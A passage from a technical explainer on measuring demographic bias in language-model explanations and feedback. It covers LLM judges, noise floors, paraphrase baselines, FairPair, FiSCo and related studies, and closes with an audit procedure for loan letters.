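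Du and colleagues read feedback from the parts of the data where the two versions differed most to find out what had changed. They reported that the models used more personal, enthusiastic language after female cues and more abstract language after male ones. When the prompt named the author, GPT-4o mini more often offered John options and gave Emily instructions. In 50 samples per group, its rate of phrases that support the student's autonomy was 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. The gap between John and Emily is small, and Alex's feedback had the lowest rate, so we can't conclude from these figures that female cues in particular reduce support for autonomy. Sampling feedback that differed strongly is a good way to discover possible biases, but it can't establish how common they are.

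### A judge that reads both texts

A human or a language model that reads both texts can identify the kind of difference between them and which group it disadvantages. In October 2024, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used a language-model judge to study ChatGPT's fairness towards the person using it, rather than towards people it describes or ranks (*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*).

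ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory or from a profile the user writes. At the time of the study, it had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats. The researchers took the first messages of real conversations, generated replies under names typical of women or men, and had GPT-4o compare pairs of replies. They did the same with names associated with different races. They tested six models on 1.1 million different messages covering 66 tasks.

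When the researchers first told the judge which reply went to which group, it labelled almost any difference as a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the groups, which contradicted its first label. They then hid which group had received each reply and asked the judge whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. The judge assessed each pair twice, once in each order, because the order can affect a judge's answer.

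A stereotyped pair can still arise by chance. One of the test messages asked about "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picks each meaning half the time whatever the user's name is. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the opposite will happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the forward rate:

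$$h = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reverse stereotype})$$

Here $h$ is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Now let the model choose education for a share $p$ of replies to women and $q$ of replies to men. If the judge considers every education-engineering pair stereotyped,

$$h = p(1-q) - (1-p)q = p - q$$

With two possible replies, the net rate is thus a signed demographic parity difference. If $p$ is 0.7 and $q$ is 0.4, the forward rate is 0.42, the reverse rate is 0.12 and $h$ is 0.30. The two replies would differ in 0.54 of pairs, but they would differ in 0.50 even if names had no effect, so the share of differing pairs is a much worse measure of bias.

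The net rate covers only differences that the judge labels as harmful stereotypes, so it would miss, for example, a model that gives one group less accurate answers on every subject. Eloundou and colleagues tested for this separately by having GPT-4o rate each reply for accuracy, clarity and other qualities, and found no significant differences by gender or race.

### Agreement with people and the rates found

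Eloundou and colleagues checked the judge by asking people to make the same decisions about replies to public messages. They sampled 50 pairs for gender and ran similar tests for the other labels. The table compares the judge's ratings with the average human ratings.

| What the judge assessed | Correlation with people | Same direction as people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
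| Asian and White stereotypes | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White stereotypes | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White stereotypes | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which reply uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |
| Which reply uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |

The judge is a reasonable substitute for people on gender but a weak one on stereotypes about Hispanic users. The researchers wrote that judges from other companies did not agree substantially better with people. But for Hispanic users, Llama 3.1 405B's correlation was 0.69, twice GPT-4o's.

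On a random sample of English messages, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer, except in a few tasks such as restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

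For GPT-4o mini, rates were also about twice as high when the name was in memory as when it was in the user's profile, though the worst tasks were nearly the same with both methods. Results for individual messages could be unstable. In the ECE example, changing "5" to "some" in the request removed the difference between the responses for the two names.

The measure detected larger effects when used to compare stages of training. Across four models and several tasks, harmful stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, as after it.

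Eloundou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for differences that nobody had specified in advance. It read seven messages at a time, each with two replies, and proposed short descriptions such as "uses simpler language". After merging duplicates, it applied each description to every pair, so each description became a scorer. The researchers kept the descriptions that fitted one group's replies more often by a statistically significant margin. With tens of thousands of pairs, even a split of 51% to 49% can be statistically significant, and people often disagreed with the judge about which reply fitted a description. The researchers therefore presented these results as a demonstration of the method rather than firm findings.

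### OpenAI's 2026 system cards

OpenAI has turned the study into a regular test and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The test now has more than 600 conversations. The user opens with a line such as "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian", the model greets them by name, and the user asks for something like a fairy tale. GPT-4o then compares the replies for harmful gender stereotypes.

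In its card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, OpenAI reported these values, where lower is better:

| Model | Overall harm |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.0100 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

OpenAI considered GPT-5.5 on a par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two, so the table does not establish a trend. Each value is the test result divided by ten, because OpenAI chose prompts that it considers about ten times as likely to produce bias as ordinary use. GPT-5.5's actual test result was therefore about 0.11. Dividing by ten is approximate, and its accuracy depends on whether that ratio still holds for newer models.

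Even after the division, the values are about ten times the 0.1% limit that Eloundou and colleagues reported in 2024 for random messages. This does not show that bias has increased, because the prompts differ and the name now appears in the conversation instead of in a stored profile or memory.

The card for GPT-5.6, from June 2026, describes the same test and gives the results in a chart. OpenAI still used GPT-4o as the judge, so the same scorer rates every model. But GPT-4o's agreement with people was measured on replies from 2024, and newer models may express stereotypes in ways it detects less well. OpenAI also selected the prompts because they produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, so the test could miss a newer model's bias on other kinds of request.

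## Separating a demographic effect from noise

Suppose a lender's system writes three letters to an applicant described as a woman, then three more from the same prompt. The average scores of the two sets will rarely be equal, because the model's output is partly random. Absolute measures such as Ind-CF are therefore usually above zero even when the protected attribute has no effect, and their average value when it has no effect is called the noise floor. A distance is evidence of a demographic effect only if it is clearly above the noise floor.

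### Calculating the noise floor

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, whatever the attribute, and an auditor generates $N$ texts per version. Each average has a variance of $s^2/N$, so the difference between two averages has a mean of zero and a variance of $2s^2/N$. For a normal variable with a mean of zero, the average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation. The noise floor is therefore

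$$\mathbb{E}\,|\bar{Q}_a-\bar{Q}_{a'}| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{N}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi N}}$$

| Texts per version | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 1.13*s* | 0.65*s* | 0.36*s* | 0.21*s* | 0.11*s* |

Halving the noise floor takes four times as many texts. Wang and colleagues reported an Ind-CF of 1.15 for COFFEE-NT on games. With three texts per version, as in COFFEE, noise alone would produce that value if $s$ were about 1.77 features. They did not report $s$, so this calculation doesn't show how much of their result was noise.

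Testing more people makes Ind-CF a more precise estimate of the floor but does not lower the floor. Testing an average absolute difference against zero is therefore uninformative, because the test will almost always find a significant difference, whether or not there is any bias. If the attribute has no effect, the $t$ statistic is about $1.32\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ people. With 100 people, it is about 13, and anything above 2 normally counts as significant.

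Noise affects the average signed difference less, because random differences in opposite directions cancel out. With $s$ at 1.77, three texts per version and 1,000 people, an attribute with no effect would give an average signed difference within 0.09 features of zero 95% of the time.

It is tempting to subtract the floor from the measured distance, but this understates real effects. Suppose the attribute adds exactly one feature to everyone's explanation, again with $s$ at 1.77 and three texts. The expected Ind-CF is then 1.42. Subtracting the floor of 1.15 leaves 0.27, about a quarter of the true effect. Squared differences do add up:

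$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{Q}_a-\bar{Q}_{a'})^2\big] = \delta^2+\frac{2s^2}{N}$$

where $\delta$ is the true effect. An auditor can estimate $s^2$ from the variation among texts written from the same prompt, subtract $2s^2/N$ from the average squared difference and take the square root. In the example this gives 1, the right answer. Lum and colleagues' correction for the variance between groups works in the same way.

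### Sampling the same prompt again

An auditor can also measure the noise floor directly by generating a second set of texts from the unchanged prompt and computing the same distance between the two sets. This doesn't require normally distributed scores, and it also works for Wasserstein and embedding distances. Du and colleagues included such a check in their study of essay feedback.

The permutation test from that study shuffles the texts between the two versions, which gives a similar comparison without generating more texts. Three texts per version are too few to test one person this way. Six texts can be divided into two sets of three in only 20 ways, and every absolute distance occurs at least twice, so the *p*-value can never be below 0.1. Shuffling within each person but averaging the distances over everyone before comparing solves this problem.

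Resampling accounts for randomness in how the model generates text, but not for the effect of editing the prompt, since any edit can change the output, even one unrelated to the demographic attribute.

### Swaps within one group

If changing "Emily" to "Jack" alters a generated letter, an auditor can check whether changing "Emily" to "Anna" alters it just as much. If so, the difference may come from the individual names rather than gender.

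*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* builds this comparison into its method, FiSCo, which sends a model the same question with several male and several female names. A second model splits each response into separate claims and checks each claim against every other response. The similarity of two responses is the share of their claims that the other response supports. FiSCo then uses a *t*-test to compare the similarities within each gender with those across genders. Lower similarity across genders suggests that the gender of the name affects the responses.

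The *t*-test probably overstates the certainty of the result because it treats the pairs of responses as independent. Ten responses per gender give 100 pairs across genders and 90 within them, but all 190 pairs come from the same 20 responses. Each response appears in 19 pairs, so one odd response can shift many similarities at once.

In the study's comparison of nine older models, FiSCo found significant gender differences on 32% of prompts for Llama 3 8B and 5% for Claude 3 Sonnet. A test with a 5% threshold should flag about 5% of prompts by chance, so Claude 3 Sonnet's result is not evidence of bias.

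### Paraphrases of the same size

The paraphrase baseline that Yang and colleagues use measures how the model reacts to new wording in general. If demographic edits change the output only as often as paraphrases do, those changes are not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to the attribute.

The demographic edit and the paraphrase it is compared with have to be of similar size. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in medical cases, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of the cases. When they reworded 60%, it changed its answer in 14%. They therefore measured what share of the tokens each demographic edit changed and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed nearly the same share. For one patient whose arms hurt after sneezing, swapping the gender changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase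 replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".

The paper's opening example uses 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's gender should not matter. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after a gender swap and to 14.1% after a paraphrase. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, but without the paraphrase comparison, the first would look like strong evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed its answer less often, but the gender swap had a slightly larger effect than the paraphrase, 7.4% against 6.0% (*p* = 0.038).

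### Which effects exceeded the baseline

Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a 2025 study that reported that gender and writing style affect language models' medical decisions more than human experts' decisions. They gave two Llama 3.1 models 100 case descriptions and asked three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They tested four edits to the descriptions: swapping the patient's gender, removing all signs of it, adding uncertain phrases, and adding colourful ones.

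They compared each edit with its paraphrase on five metrics. Three, including the share of changed answers, use only the model's final yes-or-no answer. The other two compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, so they also detect a drop in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, even though the answer is still "yes".

Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six significant results. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, to groups of 12, giving a threshold of about 0.004. Five tests were significant, all for colourful phrases on the smaller model, and none involved gender.

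They also ran a version of the resampling check with ten answers per prompt. The table counts the model-question combinations in which each edit had a significant effect. In the paraphrase column, a combination counts if at least one of the five metrics is significant.

| Edit | Exceeds sampling noise | Exceeds the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Swap gender | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Remove gender | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
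| Add uncertain phrases | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Add colourful phrases | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Of the 14 effects that exceeded sampling noise, 2 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. An auditor who had only resampled the prompts would have reported all 14. However, the two tests use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is stricter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but do not estimate how much of the drop from 14 to 2 it explains.

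The matching also worked better for gender edits than for style edits. For gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target. Style edits often rewrote more than half the text, and many of their paraphrases changed far fewer tokens than intended. An edit can more easily exceed a baseline that is too small, so the two results for colourful phrases deserve some caution.

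To check that the method could detect an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than after a paraphrase.

### Size and direction

DiscrimEval is a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. In 2023, its creators reported that Claude 2.0's answers depended on the person's race, gender and age. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of its scenarios on the two Llama models, comparing a 60-year-old white man with 14 other profiles. They measured the results in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". Describing the person as Black raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which would turn a 50% chance into 73%. But none of the 14 differences was significantly larger than the effect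 of a paraphrase.

These tests compared only the size of the changes, not their direction. A paraphrase might raise the chance of "yes" in one scenario and lower it in the next, so its effects cancel out over many decisions. A demographic edit that causes changes of the same size but nearly always favours the same group would also pass these tests. The DiscrimEval result therefore does not rule out a consistent preference.

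Yang and colleagues did test direction on professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the person's gender and asked again. They fitted the equation

$$\Delta_i = \beta\,d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in the log-odds of "professor" between the swapped biography and its baseline, $d_i$ is 1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. For both models $\beta$ was about −0.5, so making a person female cut the odds of "professor" by roughly 40%. With 4,472 biographies, chance is not a plausible explanation.

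The share of changed answers would have given a very different impression. For the larger model, it was only 0.7 percentage points higher after a gender swap than after a paraphrase, because the model was usually so confident that a shift of 0.5 did not change its answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess over paraphrasing was no longer significant, but the directional effect was still clear.

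### Limits of the paraphrase baseline

A paraphrase can change the meaning as well as the wording. In a medical case, even a small change may make a symptom sound more serious or the patient less reliable. The baseline then includes output changes caused by real differences in meaning, so a demographic effect has to be larger to exceed it. Yang and colleagues therefore read a non-significant result as "indistinguishable from the baseline" and not as proof of no effect. With 100 cases or 70 scenarios, their tests could also miss modest effects.

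A gender effect no larger than the effect of a paraphrase may still be unfair. Chance differences in wording are as likely to help most applicants as to hurt them, but a bias against women would hurt a woman every time she applied for a loan. The paraphrase baseline shows whether a model is unusually sensitive to gender, but not whether women are worse off.

The main obstacle for explanations is that Yang and colleagues' most sensitive metrics need the model's probability for each possible answer. This works when the answers are "yes" and "no", but a letter has no short list of possible answers, and the companies behind some models, including Claude, don't provide these probabilities. The paraphrase baseline still works for letters if the auditor combines it with a scorer or a distance between texts.

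### Sharing the random draws

Another remedy removes much of the random variation instead of measuring it. A language model generates each word by drawing a random number and looking up the corresponding word. Yang and colleagues point to recent work that uses the same random numbers for both versions of a prompt.

Suppose a model's letter describes an applicant's record as "excellent" with a probability of 60% for a man and 50% for a woman, and as "good" otherwise. If the word in each letter is sampled with its own random number, the two letters will differ half the time. If both letters share one random number between 0 and 1, both use "excellent" when it is below 0.5 and "good" when it is above 0.6, so they differ only 10% of the time, which is the size of the gender effect. If gender had no effect on any of the probabilities, sharing random numbers would make the two letters identical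 and the distance zero.

Sharing random draws helps less in longer texts, because after the first different word the model is continuing two different sentences. If the scores of paired texts have correlation $r$, sharing the draws lowers the noise floor from $2s/\sqrt{\pi N}$ to $2s\sqrt{(1-r)/(\pi N)}$. With three texts and a correlation of 0.5, the floor falls from 0.65$s$ to 0.46$s$. The auditor needs to control the model's random draws, which usually means running the model directly. Shared draws do not replace the paraphrase baseline, because a paraphrase can change the probabilities too.

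### FairPair

Two designs from 2024 apply these ideas to free text. In *FAIRPAIR* (Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick, 2024), the aim is to avoid sampling noise and a scorer's reaction to names at the same time. The method has four steps:

1. Generate several continuations of a prompt about John, such as "John is a man working as a counselor".
2. Generate several continuations of the same prompt about Jane.
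3. Change John to Jane throughout the first set.
4. Compare the two sets, which are now both about Jane.

The third step matters because scorers often react to identity words, as earlier examples showed. After the change, any remaining difference comes from what the model wrote about each person.

The comparison uses a measure of the difference between two texts, such as the gap between their sentiment scores. Let $B$ be the average difference between a text from one set and a text from the other, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the average differences between texts within each set. The result is

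$$F = \frac{B^2}{V_1V_2}$$

If the name makes no difference, texts from different sets differ as much as texts from the same set, and $F$ is about 1.

Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on prompts about people's occupations. $F$ ranged from 1.00 to 1.04 for word overlap and from 1.00 to 1.09 for sentiment, with InstructGPT highest on both. The differences were significant for every model except GPT-2, but even the largest difference was small compared with the random variation.

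A value of $F$ above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that one person got more positive texts. For InstructGPT, sentiment varied more in the texts about Jane (0.208) than in those about John (0.163). If the scores were normally distributed, this difference in spread would by itself raise $F$ to about 1.03. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues also looked at common phrases and found that the texts about John more often mentioned professional skills, finance and technology, while those about Jane more often mentioned family, hobbies and kindness.

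FairPair depends on the name being changed correctly in the third step. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to make the change, and at least 97.8% of the results passed their automatic checks, although GPT-3.5 occasionally added new text. The method also has no paraphrase baseline, so $F$ can rise because unfamiliar wording in the prompt affects a model's output.

*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* tested whether several methods could distinguish two sets of responses written for the same invented person from two sets written for different people. FairPair agreed with the correct answer at a rate of 0.50 and FiSCo at 0.70. A toxicity scorer that gave nearly every text a score of zero reached 0.51. FairPair often treated ordinary variation as a difference between groups. However, the test doesn't show which method better detects gender bias, because the invented people differed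 in much more than gender. For example, one was a recent graduate and the other had over ten years of work experience.

### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) proposed a way to test whether any given change to a prompt affects a model's responses. An auditor generates $k$ responses to the original prompt and $k$ to the edited one, and converts each into an embedding. The auditor then calculates two lists of similarities: one between pairs of original responses, and one between original and edited responses. If the edit has no effect, the lists should look alike. The effect size, $\omega$, is the distance between their distributions, and a permutation test shows whether it is larger than chance would produce.

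The 2024 version shuffled the similarities. This is a mistake for the same reason as FiSCo's *t*-test, because similarities that involve the same response are not independent. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), the test shuffles the responses themselves and recalculates all the similarities each time. If $c$ of $B$ shuffles give an $\omega$ at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is

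$$p = \frac{1+c}{1+B}$$

The later experiments show that $\omega$ has a noise floor too. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a medical question, then asked it again after telling it to act as someone else. Four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, gave nonsignificant values between 0.20 and 0.25, while the role of comedian gave a significant 0.32. An auditor who compared these values with zero would conclude that every role had changed the answers.

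In the 2024 study, paraphrasing a prompt produced a significant change in 5% of tests for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4 and 25% for Llama 3.1 8B. Chance alone should produce about 5%. These shares are imprecise and come from the faulty shuffle, but they fit Yang and colleagues' finding that rewording can change a model's output by more than resampling does. A significant result for a gender swap is therefore not enough to show a demographic effect. The auditor should run the same test on several paraphrases and check whether the gender swap gives a larger $\omega$ than the paraphrases do.

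The test can detect only differences that the embedding represents, and Rauba and colleagues found that its results depend on the embedding model. They also found that effects are harder to detect in long prompts, so an audit of letters based on full application files may miss some.

### A procedure for auditing explanations

An auditor of loan letters can combine these methods as follows.

1. **Fix the tests in advance.** Choose the attributes and scorers before generating any letters, and count how many results they will produce. Three attributes and four scorers, with a signed and an unsigned result for each, make 24 tests.
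2. **Write three prompts per applicant.** One is the original, one switches the attribute and one is a paraphrase that changes as many tokens as the switch. Include equal numbers of men and women, so that half the switches run in each direction. If editing a prompt lowers the score whatever the gender, the effect then cancels out in the signed result.
3. **Generate the same number of letters from each prompt.** Use the same settings throughout, and the same random draws if possible.
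4. **Calculate the signed result.** For each applicant, subtract the average score as a man from the average score as a woman, whichever was the original. Average these differences over the applicants and report a confidence interval.
5. **Calculate the unsigned result.** For each applicant, take the absolute difference between the original and the switched version, and subtract the absolute difference between the original and the paraphrase. Test whether the average is above zero. The noise floor is in both differences, so it cancels out if the letters vary about equally under all three prompts.
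6. **Correct for the number of tests.** With 24 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/24, or about 0.002.

If the total number of letters is fixed and the effect is similar for all applicants, the signed result is about equally precise whether the letters are spread over many applicants or few. The unsigned result is better with more letters per applicant, because that lowers its noise floor. For example, if $s$ is 1.77, 1,000 applicants with three letters per version and 300 applicants with ten both give a signed margin of error of about 0.09 features, but the noise floor is 1.15 in the first design and 0.63 in the second.

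The two results together indicate what kind of effect is present.

| Signed result | Unsigned result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly not zero | Clearly above zero | The attribute matters more than rewording and mostly favours one group |
| Clearly not zero | Near zero | One group has a consistent advantage, but it is no larger than the effect of rewording |
| Near zero | Clearly above zero | The attribute helps some applicants and harms others |
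| Near zero | Near zero | The audit found no effect, and the confidence intervals show how large an effect it could have missed |

An auditor who compares the letters without a scorer can still calculate the unsigned result by using an embedding distance in step 5. This method gives no signed result, so someone has to read the letters with the largest differences to find out which applicants received the worse ones.

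## Explanations of decisions about people

Someone who is refused a loan or a job may need the explanation to correct a mistake, appeal or improve the next application. A worse explanation therefore puts them at a disadvantage even if the decision is the same, whereas a customer can ignore a poor explanation of a film recommendation. An explanation can also leave out the reasons for the decision.

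### Fidelity gaps between groups

Researchers compared the quality of explanations between groups before people used language models to write them. Two 2022 papers, one by Balagopalan and colleagues and one by Dai and colleagues, studied methods that explain a trained model by approximating it. One such method, LIME, fits a simple formula that imitates the model's predictions for cases similar to the applicant's. The formula's fidelity is the share of cases in which its prediction matches the model's.

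If the formula agrees with a lender's model for 95% of men and 80% of women, one woman in five gets an explanation that implies a different decision from the one the model made. The 15-percentage-point gap is a demographic parity difference, with each explanation scored on whether it matches the model. Balagopalan and colleagues found substantial gaps of this kind in data on finance, healthcare, university admissions and criminal justice. Dai and colleagues also compared stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

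A letter doesn't make predictions, so it has no fidelity in this sense. Studies of language models have mostly scored the wording instead.

### Eight scores for one decision

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) compared explanations of identical decisions. The study used 80 prompt templates, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk assessment. Each template described a person, stated the decision and asked the model only to explain it. Each template had two versions, which differed in one or more signs of the person's gender, race, age or religion, such as a name. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each explained both versions once, which gave 400 pairs of explanations.

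Because the prompt fixes the decision, a difference in wording cannot come from a difference in outcome. However, the model justifies a decision it did not make, so the study cannot show whether models give the reasons behind their own decisions.

The table shows how far apart the two explanations in a pair were. The last column is the effect size $d$, the mean absolute difference divided by its standard deviation.

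| Score | Mean difference | Median difference | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 29.9 | 13.5 | 0.457 |
| Number of distinct reasons | 3.74 | 2.00 | 0.771 |
| Sentiment, from −1 to 1 | 0.364 | 0.078 | 0.675 |
| Hedging | 0.0096 | 0.0059 | 0.810 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 2.03 | 1.29 | 0.856 |
| Share of words that are distinct | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.590 |
| Share of specialist terms | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.774 |
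| Change when the decision is reversed | 0.126 | 0.041 | 0.573 |

The hedging score counts cautious phrases and divides by the length of the explanation $e$:

$$\text{HDS}(e) = \frac{\sum_h w_h \cdot \text{count}(h,e)}{|e|}$$

The weight $w_h$ is 3 for words such as "unclear", 2 for words such as "might" and 1 for words such as "may". "It seems the applicant may lack experience, and the evidence is unclear" has 12 words and scores (2 + 1 + 3) / 12 = 0.5. The list also gives "insufficient" a weight of 3, so a blunt refusal that cites "insufficient income" counts as heavily hedged.

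For the last score, which Veldanda calls the explanation faithfulness proxy (EFP), the model also had to justify the opposite decision about the same person. EFP is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the two justifications:

$$\text{EFP} = 1-\cos\big(\text{embed}(e_d),\,\text{embed}(e_{\neg d})\big)$$

A low value means that the model writes much the same text whether defending an approval or a refusal. Veldanda treats the score as exploratory, because two groups can have equal values whether their explanations are equally specific or equally generic. A high value is also ambiguous, because the facts of the case stay the same and a model that writes two very different justifications may just be good at arguing either side.

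### Why every result was significant

Veldanda reported statistically significant disparities on all eight scores, with corrected *p*-values below 10⁻⁶². But the tests compared absolute differences with zero instead of with the noise floor, so noise alone would have made the differences significant.

The study applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to absolute differences. This test ranks differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones, but absolute differences are never negative. If all 400 pairs differ, the *p*-value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁷, whether they differ by one word or by a hundred. The published values, from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶², therefore show little more than how many pairs had unequal scores.

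The effect sizes have a similar problem. If a difference $D$ is pure noise from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, then

$$d = \frac{\mathbb{E}|D|}{\text{SD}(|D|)} = \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{1-2/\pi}} \approx 1.32$$

By the convention the study follows, a $d$ of 0.8 or more is a large effect, so pure noise would count as a large effect. The value of $d$ depends on the shape of the distribution of differences, not on their size, so multiplying every difference by ten leaves it unchanged. It falls when most pairs barely differ and a few differ greatly. If 20% of pairs differ by some fixed amount and the rest not at all, $d$ is 0.5 whatever the amount is. So although all eight published values are below 1.32, the explanations did not necessarily differ by less than noise would produce.

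Veldanda concluded from these values that hedging and reading level vary more between groups than length does, and that religion shows the largest disparity of the demographic categories, but warned that the sample was small. Neither conclusion follows from $d$. The "large" effect on hedging is a difference of about one hedging word, such as "might", in a 200-word explanation.

A baseline could have shown how much of the differences came from the demographic cue. The study ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next word. This removes most, but often not all, of the randomness. It does not remove the effect of changed wording, which the study could have measured by using a second name from the same group or paraphrasing the template.

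Without a baseline, the ranking of the models is also hard to interpret. Qwen3 32B had an average length difference of 74.0 words, 5.9 times that of Llama 3.3 70B. It sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. This could reflect serious mistreatment, or it could be an effect of the limit on reply length. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Veldanda limited replies to 512 tokens and deleted any such reasoning before scoring. If the reasoning counted towards the limit, long reasoning would have left little room for the explanation.

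### Who received the better explanation

The signed differences are more informative because noise affects them less. Veldanda reported them for five of the eight scores. The table omits one of the five, specialist terms, because its differences were all close to zero. An asterisk marks *p* < 0.05 in a sign test, which checks whether more pairs differ in one direction than chance would explain.

| Comparison | Pairs | Words | Distinct reasons | Sentiment | Grade |
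|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* | +0.01 | −0.46 |
| Racial minorities minus White people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | −0.14 |
| Older minus younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Muslims minus Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* | +0.04 | +0.58* |
| Intersectional minorities minus the comparison group | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 | +0.01 | +0.26 |

In the paper's results, women received longer explanations than men, with more reasons, and the differences by race were small and not significant. This differs from the invented example that opens the paper, in which a White man gets a detailed reason for his rejection and a Black woman gets one curt sentence.

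Four of the 25 signed results were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The four are weaker evidence than this comparison suggests. Longer explanations tend to contain more reasons, so the two results for women may reflect a single difference. The result for Muslims' reasons had a *p*-value of 0.032, far above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.002 for 25 tests. The 40 pairs about religion come from eight templates, each answered by five models. If one template suits a Christian name better, all five models may respond in the same way, but the sign test treats their responses as five independent observations.

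The shorter explanations for Muslims would matter if confirmed, because an applicant who is given fewer reasons has less to respond to. A study with more religious templates and several replies to each could show whether the difference is real.

### Two instructions to be fair

Veldanda then tried to reduce the differences in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 120B, the two models where they were largest. One instruction to the models, called "blind", was to ignore personal characteristics and reason only from objective facts. Another, called "fairness", was to give equally detailed and respectful explanations whatever the person's background.

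Six of the 32 comparisons with the original results showed a significant reduction in the difference between the two versions. Four of these were in EFP, where the average difference fell from 0.344 to about 0.02 in GPT-OSS and from 0.128 to between 0.02 and 0.03 in Qwen3. The models may have become equally specific for both people or equally vague, and the score can't be used to tell which. The other two were in the number of reasons GPT-OSS gave, where the difference fell from 4.2 to just under 3.2.

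Neither instruction significantly reduced differences in length, sentiment, hedging or vocabulary. For Qwen3, the average difference in length rose from 74.0 to 101.1 words under the blind instruction, but not significantly. Veldanda suggests that inequalities of style come from the models' original training and that instructions may not be able to remove them. But the instructions would also have had little effect if most of the differences were unrelated to demographics, because telling a model to ignore someone's gender cannot remove differences that gender did not cause.

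### Written coaching for call-centre staff

Some systems assess a person and write the feedback in the same step. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) studies models that assess employees from transcripts of their customer calls. Each model answers questions such as whether the employee acknowledged the customer's concern, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. It also writes coaching notes on the employee's strengths and areas for improvement, each with a score out of 100. Such assessments can affect pay and promotion.

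The study tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts, changing one thing at a time. For gender, it swapped names and pronouns. For ethnicity and religion, it either changed only the name or also added phrases such as "Gracias" or "Inshallah". It also tested the effect of adding information from outside the call, such as the employee's earlier scores or coaching notes. The table gives averages over the models.

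| What changed | Yes-or-no answers that flipped | Change in the improvement notes' score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6.8% | 3.5 |
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.0% | 5.4 |
| Ethnicity, name and phrases | 9.7% | 5.5 |
| Religion, name only | 6.3% | 5.1 |
| Religion, name and phrases | 9.2% | 5.4 |
| Earlier performance scores | 9.0% | 14.9 |
| Earlier coaching notes | 16.4% | 25.6 |

Adding the phrases made the yes-or-no answers flip about 50% more often but barely changed the score of the written notes, so an audit of the notes alone would have missed the effect. Earlier coaching notes had by far the largest effect. Although they are not a protected attribute, they could carry bias forward, because an employee who once received unfairly harsh notes may receive harsher ones next time.

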